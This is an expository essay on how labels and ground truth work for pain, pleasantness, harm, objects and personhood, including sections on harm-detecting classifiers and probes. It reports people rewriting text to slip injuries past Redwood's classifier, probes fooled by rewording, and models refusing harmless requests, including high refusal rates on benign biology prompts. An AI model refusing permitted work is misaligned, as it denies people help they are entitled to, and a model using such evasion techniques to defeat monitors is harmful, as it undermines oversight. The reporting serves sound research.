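Lopez Martinez, Rudovic and Picard (2017), in *Personalized Automatic Estimation of Self-reported Pain Intensity from Facial Expressions*, tried to allow for the fact that some people show pain more than others. They calculated an expressiveness score for each patient by averaging this ratio over the patient's clips:

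(observer's rating + 1) / (patient's rating + 1)

The ratios for the clips in the top and bottom rows of the table are 6/10 = 0.60 and 3/7 ≈ 0.43. A model that used these scores predicted patients' ratings much better than one that didn't. But the method first needs some of the patient's own ratings, so it can't help with someone who has never been able to give one.

Infants and animals cannot report their pain, but some adults with limited communication can, which provides some indirect evidence. In *Specific Behavioral Responses Rather Than Autonomic Responses*, people with intellectual and developmental disabilities who had higher facial scores also reported more pain. Their expressions were stronger than the comparison group's at every level of stimulation, so a detector calibrated on that group might overestimate their pain. *Pain Cues in People With Dementia* describes how researchers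 often compare facial cues with pain scales completed by observers. Several of those scales already include facial expressions, so some of the agreement is circular.

For a newborn or a dog, people can also use the cause of the pain as a label. BioVid, a large dataset of healthy volunteers, labels each clip with the strength of the painful stimulus. But the same stimulus can hurt one person more than another, and Bi and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on laboratory pain did markedly worse on patients. Vets and nurses can also check whether the signs of pain fade after a painkiller. All of this is evidence of pain, but none of it shows how intense the pain feels. A facial score validated on adults also may not suit a baby's face, let alone a dog's.

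A patient's report is the best available stand-in for ground truth, although two people in the same pain may rate it differently. Adding observers would give a more reliable estimate of what the face shows, but it wouldn't reveal pain that the face doesn't show. Disagreement about how much pain a patient is in comes mostly from error and missing information, not from different values.

### Pleasant videos and the people in them

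In *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) wanted models to predict how videos affect people's wellbeing. They collected 61,046 short videos from Reddit and Instagram and removed the sound. About 13 people watched each video and chose, from a list of 27 emotions, the ones it made them feel most strongly. The best model's top choice was among the viewers' top three emotions for 68.9% of the test videos. Always answering "amusement" would have scored 35.7%.

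For a second dataset, raters compared pairs of videos and chose the more pleasant one. The best model agreed with them on 86.7% of pairs; guessing would give 50%. It correctly ordered 44.6% of lists of three or four videos, compared with 17% for guessing. These models date from 2022, and current ones may well do better.

The score for pairs looks high partly because of which pairs the team kept. Nine people judged each pair that got through the early rounds, and it entered the dataset only if at least eight agreed. Suppose raters choose independently. The chance that a pair passes depends on how divided people in general are about it:

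| Share of people who prefer the more popular video | Chance that at least 8 of 9 raters agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 95% | 93% |

So the test leaves out most of the pairs that people disagree about. Raters were also instructed to pick the video they thought *other* workers would find more pleasant, which reduced disagreement further. Someone who loves spiders should therefore rate a spider video lower. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model can predict common tastes, but it can't show that people agree about what is good for them.

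The labels also don't record the welfare of the people on screen. Some of the videos came from the Reddit forums HadToHurt, instant_regret and IdiotsInCars, where viewers may enjoy watching other people's misfortune. Empathic pain is one of the 27 emotions, but it refers to the viewer's pain. Raters who were unsure about a pair could imagine standing next to the person holding the camera, rather than being the person who gets hurt. A system that searched for the highest pleasantness score would therefore take harm to the people in a video into account only if it upset viewers.

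Even for the viewer, pleasure is only part of wellbeing. Mazeika and colleagues chose it because they consider it the least contentious intrinsic good. They contrast it with watch time, which recommendation systems often maximise, even though it can be high for videos that leave people angry or envious. Pleasantness is probably a better target, but a person could enjoy every video in a long evening and still wish afterwards that they had gone to bed.

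For the emotion labels, the full spread of viewers' answers stands in for ground truth. More labels would measure that spread more precisely but would not remove the disagreement. If half of all viewers would find a video amusing, a sample of 13 estimates that share with a standard error of about 14 percentage points, and a sample of 1,300 reduces the error to about 1.4. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness, but much of it occurs because people react differently to the same video, and those differences are not errors.

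### Who finds a picture harmful

Judging harm is different because people want to use the answer to make a decision, such as whether an image generator should produce a picture. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people in the United States and Britain to rate 1,000 generated pictures along with the prompts that produced them. They recruited roughly equal numbers from 30 groups defined by gender, age and ethnicity. The resulting dataset, DIVE, has about 32 ratings per picture.

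Overall reliability was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That figure exaggerates how much people disagree about pictures in general, because the team deliberately selected disputed ones. The raters answered separately how harmful they found each picture and how harmful others would find it. These are the average answers, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (completely):

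| Raters | Harmful to me | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |

The averages for the three age groups were almost identical. The gap between Black and White raters was 0.43 points for harm to themselves and 0.20 for harm to others, so part of the disagreement disappears when people answer the same question. "How harmful do you find this?" is about a different person for each rater, and two people can give opposite answers that are both true.

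Random carelessness can't explain all the remaining disagreement, because it wouldn't make people agree more with their own group than with outsiders. Among Black raters aged 18 to 27, agreement was 39% higher within the group than with outsiders, and among those aged 28 to 43 it was 30% higher. For most groups the difference was small, though, and people within every group disagreed a lot. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would help separate lasting differences of opinion from noise.

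Rastogi and colleagues then simulated an ordinary safety review, in which about five people rate a picture and their scores are averaged. They drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, and repeated this 100 times. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, Black, South Asian and Latinx raters each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would probably have passed. White raters would probably have passed 17 that the others flagged. These are small shares of a set chosen to be controversial, but a company that hired its reviewers mostly from one group would keep missing the same kinds of picture.

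Voting can hide a minority's view even when its members agree completely. Suppose that 10% of people recognise an insult in a picture and the other 90% see nothing wrong. If five random people vote, the chance that at least three call it harmful is

10 · 0.1³ · 0.9² + 5 · 0.1⁴ · 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

or less than 1%. Adding voters makes this worse, because a larger sample represents the 90% more reliably. Average accuracy hid the waterbirds on land in much the same way.

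Before DIVE, five reviewers trained in safety policy judged each of these pictures. They rated 24% of the pictures unsafe by majority vote. They missed a large share of the bias-category pictures that were harmful according to the varied group's most common rating, but did better on sexual and violent ones. Rastogi and colleagues didn't know the reviewers' backgrounds, so they couldn't tell whether the policy or the people caused the difference.

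Some of this disagreement is about facts. A rater who doesn't know a particular stereotype may see an ordinary picture, and an explanation might change that rater's mind. The form let people answer that they were unsure because they lacked the cultural context. Other disagreements would remain after any explanation. For example, one prompt was "a group of typical scientists". If the generator returned five white men, two raters might agree on what the picture shows and how most people would react to it, but still disagree about whether it does any harm worth preventing.

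### Object labels are conventions too

Someone could object that none of this is special to values, because people also decide what counts as a gun or a desk. ImageNet, which many of the earlier experiments used, strongly supports this objection. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that ImageNet's original annotators only confirmed or rejected one proposed label, rather than choosing among the 1,000 categories. That label usually came from the search term that had found the picture.

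In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that showed nothing from any ImageNet category. A third of the images needed more than one label. For example, a photograph labelled "computer mouse" also showed a keyboard, a desk and a phone.

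Researchers in earlier relabelling efforts found more than one valid label on 11.0% to 21.6% of the images they examined. These figures differ partly because of the labelling rules. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to mark every visible object, but the result depended on how hard each person looked, so they changed the rule to marking objects that stand out on first viewing. They also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun and whether a television in a mirror counts as a television. They kept the label in such cases and added a tag for imitations or reflections.

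So ordinary object labels do contain conventions, and a benchmark can report precise scores against them for years. Even so, the relabelling shows two ways in which objects are easier to label. First, facts outside the picture can often settle a dispute. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from the American sidewinder. Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to sidewinder. Second, better-informed labels help more than additional ones. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that, for such fine distinctions, one expert's label is better than the average of ten from untrained workers.

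People also change their minds about objects when someone points out what they missed. In an earlier case study by some of the same researchers, trained annotators reviewed difficult images where their labels differed from the answers of the language model GPT-4o. They accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that some image classifiers matched a careful relabelling better than ImageNet's original labels did. A model can therefore be more accurate than the labels people gave it, and people can confirm this by looking again.

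The same can happen with pain. A nurse who rated a patient's pain at 2 will usually revise the rating after hearing the patient say 8. A rater can also revise a harm label after learning what a symbol means. But where harm depends on what people value, it is unclear who the expert would be. The people a picture insults know most about how the insult feels, but they aren't necessarily the right judges of whether to ban it.

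Conventions can produce agreement about harm as well. DIVE came from a larger collection of about 5,200 pictures, all submitted as unsafe. On 78% of them, either all five trained reviewers called the picture unsafe or none did. Written policies and training seem to make harm labels fairly consistent, much as Volkov and colleagues' rules did for desks. But the reviewers agreed partly because they followed the same policy, and they still passed many biased pictures that other people found harmful. A company can have good reasons for choosing such a policy, but a classifier that matches it perfectly can still pass pictures that people find harmful.

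Labels for objects and values therefore both depend on convention, though to different degrees, but the choice of convention matters much more for values. Many people would care whose idea of a harmful stereotype an image generator follows, while few would mind if ImageNet counted toy guns as guns.

### Replacing the single right answer

Instead of using a majority label, researchers can score a model on how well it predicts the share of people who give each answer. If 60% of people would call a picture harmless and 40% would call it harmful, the correct prediction is that split, and researchers can check it by asking more people. They can then hide the answers, test a method and measure its errors, much as they do with visual concepts.

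A more detailed version of this task is to predict how each group would answer. Rastogi and colleagues tested this on a small open model from Google's Gemma family. The model's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.02 with the raters' scores when the prompt said nothing about the raters, and 0.23 when it described the rater's gender, age and ethnicity. The gain was about the same for every group, so it may come more from the changed prompt than from the model having learned how the groups differ. Larger models might do much better.

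Researchers could also use worst-group accuracy, as in the bird experiments, and judge a safety filter by the group whose ratings it matches least. They would have to choose the groups first, and DIVE's 30 groups don't separate raters by religion or disability, though some of its pictures concern those subjects.

Each of these scores can measure whether a model predicts what people think. A developer whose model correctly predicts the 60–40 split still has to decide whether to show the picture. Blocking whatever any group finds harmful would protect more people from insult, but it would also block many pictures that most people want. Predicting the ratings more accurately would not settle how to weigh that protection against the loss of those pictures.

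## Detectors of harmful text that rely on surface features

People disagree about some kinds of harm much less than others. Almost everyone would agree that a character in a story who loses a hand has suffered an injury. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes how Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the fairly clear concept of injury to test how close a detector could come to never failing. One language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence contained an injury. If the chance was too high, the system threw the sentence away and tried again.

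### An injury classifier from 2022

Under the written definition Redwood gave its labellers, a sentence counted if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an earlier injury was worse than it had seemed. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted too. Under the core definition, an injury didn't have to be bad on balance, so a surgeon's cut might well count. According to one explanation of the project, the exact definition didn't matter much, as long as people applied it consistently and a model could reason about it.

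The team tested the classifier on 100,033 ordinary story snippets, and it missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. It missed so few partly because the threshold was very strict, rejecting any sentence with more than a 0.18% estimated chance of injury. As a result, it also rejected 24.5% of the harmless sentences, and only about one in eleven rejected sentences contained an injury. Story quality hardly fell, because the system could try up to 100 sentences, but the team didn't know whether such a strict threshold would work for other tasks.

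To find the remaining failures, the team paid people to write passages with injuries that the classifier would miss, then trained the classifier on those passages. In one example, a character insists that he is fine, and a friend points out that he now has only one hand. No word in the exchange describes a wound. After this training, people using Redwood's editing tool needed 26 minutes to find another failure, up from 13. The training made no difference on the ordinary snippets, where classifiers with and without it each missed only two injuries.

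Redwood later said its original announcement had been too positive in tone. It had hoped for a system with no detectable failures, but this one still failed on random samples. A team member took about 40 minutes to produce a sentence that plainly described a man's instant death, yet the classifier put the chance of injury at only 0.10%. The team also suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the contractors' examples, which would be a new shortcut.

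The team thought it had made avoidable mistakes, such as training mostly on borderline injuries and retraining too rarely, and it didn't conclude that the method could never work. The classifier was also tiny by current standards. One reader found that GPT-3 recognised the man's death when prompted to go through the text step by step, although nobody had searched for sentences that would fool GPT-3.

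### Probes that respond to wording

As a language model reads a request, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on those numbers to detect harmful requests, so a detector no longer needs to be a separate model. Probes need little extra computation because the model produces the numbers anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's work on probes for its own models.

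Detectors of harmful text can score very well on familiar data. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores, which penalise both missed harm and false alarms, of 99%, 83% and 84% on three benchmarks. It concludes that the model's internal state already contains the information needed for safety. But it covers only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and leaves resistance to deliberate attacks for later work.

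*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines what probes trained to detect harmful requests learn. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but a simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well, usually scoring above 95%. When the probes were trained on one collection of harmful requests and tested on two others, they recognised between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests.

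This was possible because the harmful requests in the training data came from different datasets than the harmless ones, with their own style and vocabulary. A probe could therefore tell them apart by source, much as the pneumonia network recognised the hospital. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests detectors on whole datasets that were left out of their training. Of its 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A detector that recognised which of these eleven datasets a prompt came from could label it correctly without using its meaning.

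Lower performance on new data doesn't prove that a detector relied on surface features. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) summarises work in which AUC was 8 to 16 points lower on unseen datasets, but dataset-specific features did not turn out to cause the gap. To identify a shortcut, researchers need examples in which relying on it gives the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues built harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. They had GPT-4o replace the dangerous part of each harmful request with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes for detecting harmful text correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the new requests as harmless. GPT-4o then rephrased the innocent versions of two datasets without changing their meaning. Accuracy on these rose from 21–37% to 83–100%, so the original phrasing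 had probably caused most of the errors. Rephrasing may also have helped by making odd requests like "How to make a bread" sound more natural.

The team also used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. One is a question about how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a computer program. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts as harmful.

Yet when Wang and colleagues asked the same language models directly whether ordinary requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. This suggests that the models contained more information about harm than the probes were using. It doesn't show that a direct question would have solved the bread problem, because the figures don't cover the altered requests.

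David and Fomin combined the two approaches by adding an instruction to classify the request and applying the probe at the end of that instruction. This raised AUC on unseen datasets by up to about four points. Telling the model to choose between meaningless classes A and B helped about as much as naming the classes "malicious" and "benign". They don't claim that the improved probe detects true harmfulness.

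### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

A stricter test keeps the topic the same and changes what the person wants to do. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) collected 450 pairs of requests, each with one harmful and one legitimate request on the same topic. For example, a request to spread a malicious program and a request to analyse it after an attack use much of the same vocabulary.

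On an ordinary test, probes from five models had AUCs of 0.996 to 0.999. On the main set of 70 pairs, these fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. Schwarz had set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of familiar harmful requests. At that setting, the Llama probe blocked all 70 harmful requests but also 69 of the 70 harmless ones, which would make it nearly useless to a security analyst.

The same probes wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of the XSTest prompts, compared with 40% to 80% in the earlier study. Some of the difference may be because Schwarz's probes took the strongest signal from anywhere in the request, while those of Wang and colleagues mainly used its last token (a word or part of one). So alarming words don't trigger false alarms in every probe, but a probe that handles them well can still flag a harmless request because its topic is dangerous.

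Schwarz's probes picked up more than vocabulary. Classifiers trained on the same data but using only word or character frequencies scored 0.54 to 0.57 on the pairs, barely better than guessing.

Training new probes on the pairs largely fixed the problem. They scored 0.98 or more on held-out pairs and 0.93 to 0.98 on two other sets of pairs. But a word-frequency classifier trained on the pairs also scored about 0.95, and adding the probes' information to text-only classifiers brought no measurable gain. The new probes might detect the difference between attacking and defending from information the network had already extracted, as the new last layer did with Waterbirds, or they might rely on other words that correlate with that difference.

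### Harmfulness and refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so a probe for harmful text might also be detecting that the model is about to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in three open models.

Chat software adds fixed markers after the user's request to show that it is the model's turn. The team compared the model's internal state at the end of the request with its state at the last marker. At each point, they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it answered. When the model wrongly refused a harmless request, its state was typically closer to the harmless average at the end of the request, but closer to the refused average at the last marker. The model apparently represented these requests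 as harmless and refused them anyway.

Zhao and colleagues tested causation by following harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Shifting the model's internal state in the direction of harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting it in the direction of refusal generally left the answer at "No". This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the model's judgement depends on its representation of harmfulness.

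Other studies have found similar structure. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model that detects harm in its middle layers. The change that produces a refusal is strongest in later layers, in a direction nearly unrelated to the one for harm detection. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) divides harm into 55 narrower concepts and finds that a single direction captures much of what they share.

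Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, checked the separation in 15 models, using requests on which models disagree. Take the requests that exactly one of models A and B refused. Let π_AB be the chance that A's harm score is higher for a request A refused than for one it answered, and π_BA the same for B. Then calculate

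Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

On these requests, B answered whatever A refused. If both harm scores depended only on the request, a score that matched A's refusals 70% of the time would match B's only 30% of the time, giving a Π of 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. If each score followed its own model's refusals, both figures could be 0.7, giving a Π of 0.4. As a benchmark, the model's probability of opening with a refusal gave a Π of 0.45 to 0.49. The harm score at the end of the request was largely independent of refusal, as Zhao and colleagues had found.

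But a signal that is independent of refusal can still be a poor measure of harm. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from their signal that correctly classified 79% to 100% of the harmless XSTest prompts that the models had refused. When Mishra and colleagues tested the detector on reworded requests, a word-frequency classifier ranked them by harm better than the detector did in all 15 models. Reading the models' internal state just before the reply worked better, catching 44% of harmful requests, compared with 32% for the models' own refusals at the same number of false alarms. But that reading mostly followed the model's decision to refuse, so it offers little independent protection when the decision is wrong.

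A model's refusals also may not draw on everything it represents about right and wrong. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) copied parts of the internal state of the model OLMo-3 between matched requests. The model's refusals depended on a narrow signal of harm, whereas its moral judgements used a much broader representation. A Llama model's refusals did draw on broader moral content, so the result isn't universal. Still, OLMo-3 provides a small, measurable example of the difference between what a system represents about values and what governs its behaviour, the distinction that divided Hibbard's critics.

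### Refusals of harmless requests

Older tests of needless refusal have become too easy for many 2026 models, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). On a harder test, OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless prompts that tend to look dangerous, a separate filter still blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Nearly three quarters of the apparent refusals therefore came from the filter, and retraining the model to be less sensitive to wording would not remove them.

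Refusal rates can be much higher on specialised subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses biology research prompts, the older Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless ones 91.7% of the time, though there were only 12 of these, each tried five times. Across all the prompts, including borderline ones, Opus 4.7 refused 97% of the time and DeepSeek R1 never refused. Some of Opus 4.7's refusals may reflect a deliberate policy of caution about biology. A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the developer accepts many false alarms or the model mistakes technical vocabulary for danger.

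Researchers often count refusals by searching replies for stock refusal phrases, which can give the wrong rate. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% when the full replies were judged, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. The method undercounted refusals by Claude Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, giving 7.0% instead of 11.5%.

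### Who decided the right answers

Like the bird experiments, these tests set a misleading feature against the intended concept, but they differ in where the right answer comes from.

| Test | Misleading feature | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | Species labels on the original photographs |
| Injury stories | No direct mention of a wound | Paid labellers with a written definition |
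| "Bread" requests | Phrasing of a harmful request | GPT-4o's innocent replacements |
| XSTest | Alarming words | The benchmark's authors |
| Matched pairs | Dangerous topic | One researcher with a written rubric |

An expert can check whether a bird is a gull by looking at it, but the harm labels for the matched pairs rest on one person's judgment. Schwarz labelled all 900 requests, calling a request harmful if fulfilling it would materially help to cause harm. An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with 94.2% of the labels. Leaving out the 18 pairs in which it contradicted a label changed the AUCs by at most 0.023, so the main result doesn't depend on a few doubtful cases. But agreement between a person and a model trained on human writing shows only that the rubric is fairly clear.

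Whether a request is harmful sometimes also depends on facts outside the text. A request to test a company's defences may be legitimate from its own security team and harmful from anyone else. Schwarz could label only the content of the request, since a probe that reads the text cannot verify who sent it.

These tests are possible because some cases are clear. Stopping a computer program, for example, hurts no one, so a probe that flags it as harmful is wrong. The tests are much less informative about requests on which informed people disagree, as the raters of generated pictures did.

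Redwood's project shows how quickly a search for a classifier's mistakes can lead to cases that people label differently, even with a concept as plain as injury. Two labellers disagreed on 0.39% of ordinary snippets, but on 10.2% of those that people had rewritten to get past the classifier. The writers had to lower the classifier's score while keeping an injury in the text, which pushed them towards borderline cases. Ziegler and colleagues could send the disagreements to a trusted auditor, who applied Redwood's definition. With a concept like harm, the people who disagree may not accept the auditor's definition.

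## “Person” in vision and in ethics

Redwood's labellers had to decide whether a sentence described an injury to a living person or animal, but they didn't have to settle who counts as a person. In vision, "person" means roughly a living human body. In ethics, it means a being with a special claim to protection, such as a right not to be killed. Nearly everyone a car's detector should find is a person in both senses, but each sense has its own unclear cases.

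### Cases that someone can check

These scenes can fool a detector, and sometimes a human driver too:

| What the camera shows | How to find out whether a person is there |
|---|---|
| A mannequin at a bus stop | Touch it, or look for body heat |
| A life-size poster of a runner | Measure its depth with lidar |
| A figure in a glass door | Look behind the glass |
| A blanket on the ground | Lift it |

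There is a fact about whether someone is under a blanket, even though a car travelling at 40 mph can't lift it to check. Two people who disagreed about a picture of the blanket would both accept lifting it as the test. Whether a reflection is labelled "person" is a matter of convention. The detector's purpose usually settles such questions, including whether wheelchair users count as "pedestrians".

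### Cases that a full description leaves open

In ethics, people can agree on every physical fact about a being and still disagree about whether it is a person. Biologists know a great deal about chimpanzees' brains and abilities, but learning the rest might not end the argument over how much chimpanzees matter. People who disagree about whether an embryo is a person can accept the same embryology.

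Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman, suffered severe brain damage in 1990. Her husband wanted doctors to remove her feeding tube, and her parents wanted them to keep it. She died in 2005, after the courts allowed the tube's removal. Better evidence could have helped with the factual parts of the family's dispute, which were whether she was aware of anything and what she would have wanted. But someone could accept that she would never be conscious again and still believe that doctors must keep any living human being alive.

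The physical facts may settle these cases once we choose the right criterion, such as the ability to feel, but people disagree about the criterion. Many philosophers believe there is a correct one, and they may be right. To score an AI's answers against it, though, researchers would need a way to find it that doesn't rely on the disputed judgements, and nobody has a method that all sides accept.

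Digital minds, meaning programs with thoughts or feelings of their own, would add another difficulty, because nobody knows how to tell whether a program feels anything, even with its complete code. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, try to avoid that question by treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer. They argue that communities can grant these separately. Maritime law lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for harm it caused, although nobody thinks the ship is conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, partly because the local Māori regard it as an ancestor. A court might similarly need someone to hold responsible when an AI agent outlives its owner, keeps paying for its own servers and then causes harm.

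This is a sensible way to think about legal status, but it has a serious problem as an account of who matters morally. On this view, a society that denied personhood to enslaved people would not have been wrong about any fact, because there was no fact about personhood beyond what communities recognised. Leibo and colleagues could still call slavery a terrible way to live together, but many people want to say that the slaveholders were also mistaken about the people they enslaved.

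### What the labels leave out

Yudkowsky argues that redrawing a category after a change of ontology is a value judgement. Carbon-14 was the example in the utility rebinding problem, and chimpanzees are an example for the category "person". People are used to dealing with whole human minds. Once they learn that a mind consists of many parts and abilities, they have to decide how to value a being that has only some of them. A chimpanzee can reason about means and ends and has some empathy, but it doesn't use recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases.

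Suppose someone replaces "person" with a rule based only on these three abilities, which can occur in 2³ = 8 combinations. The old category settles two of them, since ordinary adults have all three abilities and stones have none. Each of the other six could go either way, so 2⁶ = 64 rules agree with the old category, and half of them count the chimpanzee as a person. If we require that gaining an ability never stops a being from counting as a person, 18 rules remain, and 13 of them include the chimpanzee. These numbers depend on which abilities are on the list, so they are not an argument for including chimpanzees. But anyone who adopts one of the 18 rules has decided whether chimpanzees count, even if they thought they were only translating an old word into new terms.

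Engineers could limit the damage by carrying over the clear cases and having the system ask people about the rest. That works only if the system can still recognise the people it is supposed to ask, and recognising a programmer depends on the same concept of "person".

Yudkowsky also argues that an AI can't learn a consideration from labels that the consideration never influenced. For example, an AI might be trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. None of those people were on life support, so whoever labelled the pictures never had to consider whether a body that breathes without most of its brain is alive in the sense that matters.

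A pedestrian dataset may not include anyone under a blanket either, but its annotators already have a rule that covers this case, and would know how to label the image if somebody lifted the blanket. The Greeks would have had to work out what they thought about Schiavo before they could label her.

The argument holds for such a narrow set of labels but is too strong as a claim about learning in general. The Greeks also wrote about souls, mercy and when killing is wrong, and a reader of those works could make a decent guess about how they would have approached Schiavo's case. Today's language models have been trained on the arguments about the case itself. They can learn the considerations on each side from these arguments, but not a consensus, because people disagreed.

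### Caring about what nobody can see

Even where everyone agrees about who is a person, it is hard to specify that an AI should care about people. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth traces the difficulty to latent variables, which are things that a model of the world infers instead of observing directly. People want others to be happy, including strangers they will never meet. They don't just want others to look happy, since a smile may be a grimace. Wentworth represents a person as someone who chooses the action *a* that maximizes

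E[u(Z) | observations, a]

Here Z stands for the latent variables in the person's own model of the world, such as other people's happiness, and u measures how good they are. The person wants u(Z) itself to be high, and the expectation E is only their estimate of it.

An AI could easily learn to serve the estimate instead. Suppose it shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. They rank a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but they don't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people mainly want to keep genocides out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions would not solve this, because they would have to predict the consequences, possibly using concepts they don't have. Someone who lived before modern science, for example, could hardly have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering.

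A latent variable may also correspond to nothing real. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants actual ghosts to be happy, and if there are none, it is unclear what an AI should do for that person. The AI has no ghosts to make happy if it uses its own model of the world, and its predictions will be worse if it adopts the person's model.

"Person" in vision already has much of this structure. A driver wants to avoid a person hidden under a blanket as well as people visible on camera. Annotators who work only from photographs will label the blanket as a blanket, and a detector can match all their labels while missing the person. The human simulator in the puzzle about the diamond in the vault fails in the same way. Engineers can fix the problem for blankets by staging scenes with actors and labelling the images according to where they know each actor was.

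In computer vision, "person" refers to human bodies, which certainly exist, but in ethics the word can depend on things that may not. For example, some people believe that an embryo is a person because it has a soul. If there are no souls, an AI that tried to act on those people's values would have to guess what they would care about instead, and they might reject both the guess and the claim that souls don't exist.

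Wentworth thinks the conceptually difficult part is pointing an AI at human values, not the values themselves. If so, vision is a good place to practise, because researchers can stage a scene with someone under a blanket and check whether a model recognises the person. But even a perfect method for pointing an AI at what people mean by "person" would not settle the dispute about embryos, because people mean different things by the word.

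### Whether different minds settle on the same categories

The most hopeful reply is that some categories are so useful for prediction that almost any mind will learn them. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes such categories as simple summaries that keep only the information relevant to prediction. Someone who has examined one tree can predict a lot about others, so even an alien might well have a concept of trees. If "person" is like "tree", an AI will probably have the concept already, and its makers will need only a few examples to identify it.

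There is a fair amount of evidence that ordinary objects fall into natural categories. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the category before they hear its name. Separately trained neural networks also develop similar internal representations, and engineers have had some success in combining parts of different networks. One objection is that these networks learn from human photographs and writing, so their similarity may come partly from the data. In a discussion of *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), one commenter suspected that even "chair" isn't a natural category, because what rocking chairs and airplane seats have in common is that one person can sit on them.

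Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, which requires each part of the evidence to reveal the variable by itself, also applies differently to the two senses of "person". "There is a human body here" comes fairly close to meeting this requirement, since seeing a hand or a face would be enough. "There is someone here who can still think and feel" does not, because a doctor could have learned very little about Schiavo's mind from her hands. An AI might still have a concept that matches this second sense, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

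A weaker version of the hypothesis says that there are a limited number of useful categories and that different minds pick different ones. An AI might then have separate concepts of a living human body, a being that can reason and a being that can suffer. All three apply to an ordinary adult, but only some apply to chimpanzees, embryos or Schiavo, so someone would still have to choose between them. This resembles the choice between the word and the smile in HappyFaces, except that people disagree about which concept they mean by "person".

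There is less evidence about values. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes work on natural latents for mostly using examples such as gases, dogs and trees, and very rarely friendship or goodness. Its list of harder concepts to try includes consciousness, which matters to many people's idea of a person.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, looked for moral categories inside 23 models. For each category, they averaged a model's internal states for the most typical actions. They then measured the similarity between the averages for opposite categories, on a scale from −1 (pointing in opposite directions) to 1 (pointing in the same direction).

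| Opposite categories | Average similarity | Models with a similarity above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 of 23 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |

People also consider some actions more typical of a category than others; for example, killing is a more typical harm than slapping. The models' internal states preserved this ordering only modestly, with an average rank correlation of 0.37 even at each model's best layer.

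These results are less bad than they sound. Caring for a child and hurting one both involve a child, so a model could represent them similarly and still tell them apart. A linear readout recovered care and harm better than any other pair, though it explained only 34% of the variation even in the best model. Each human judgement also came from a single annotator, so no model could have matched them all closely. Even so, the match is much weaker than the hopeful version of the hypothesis would predict.

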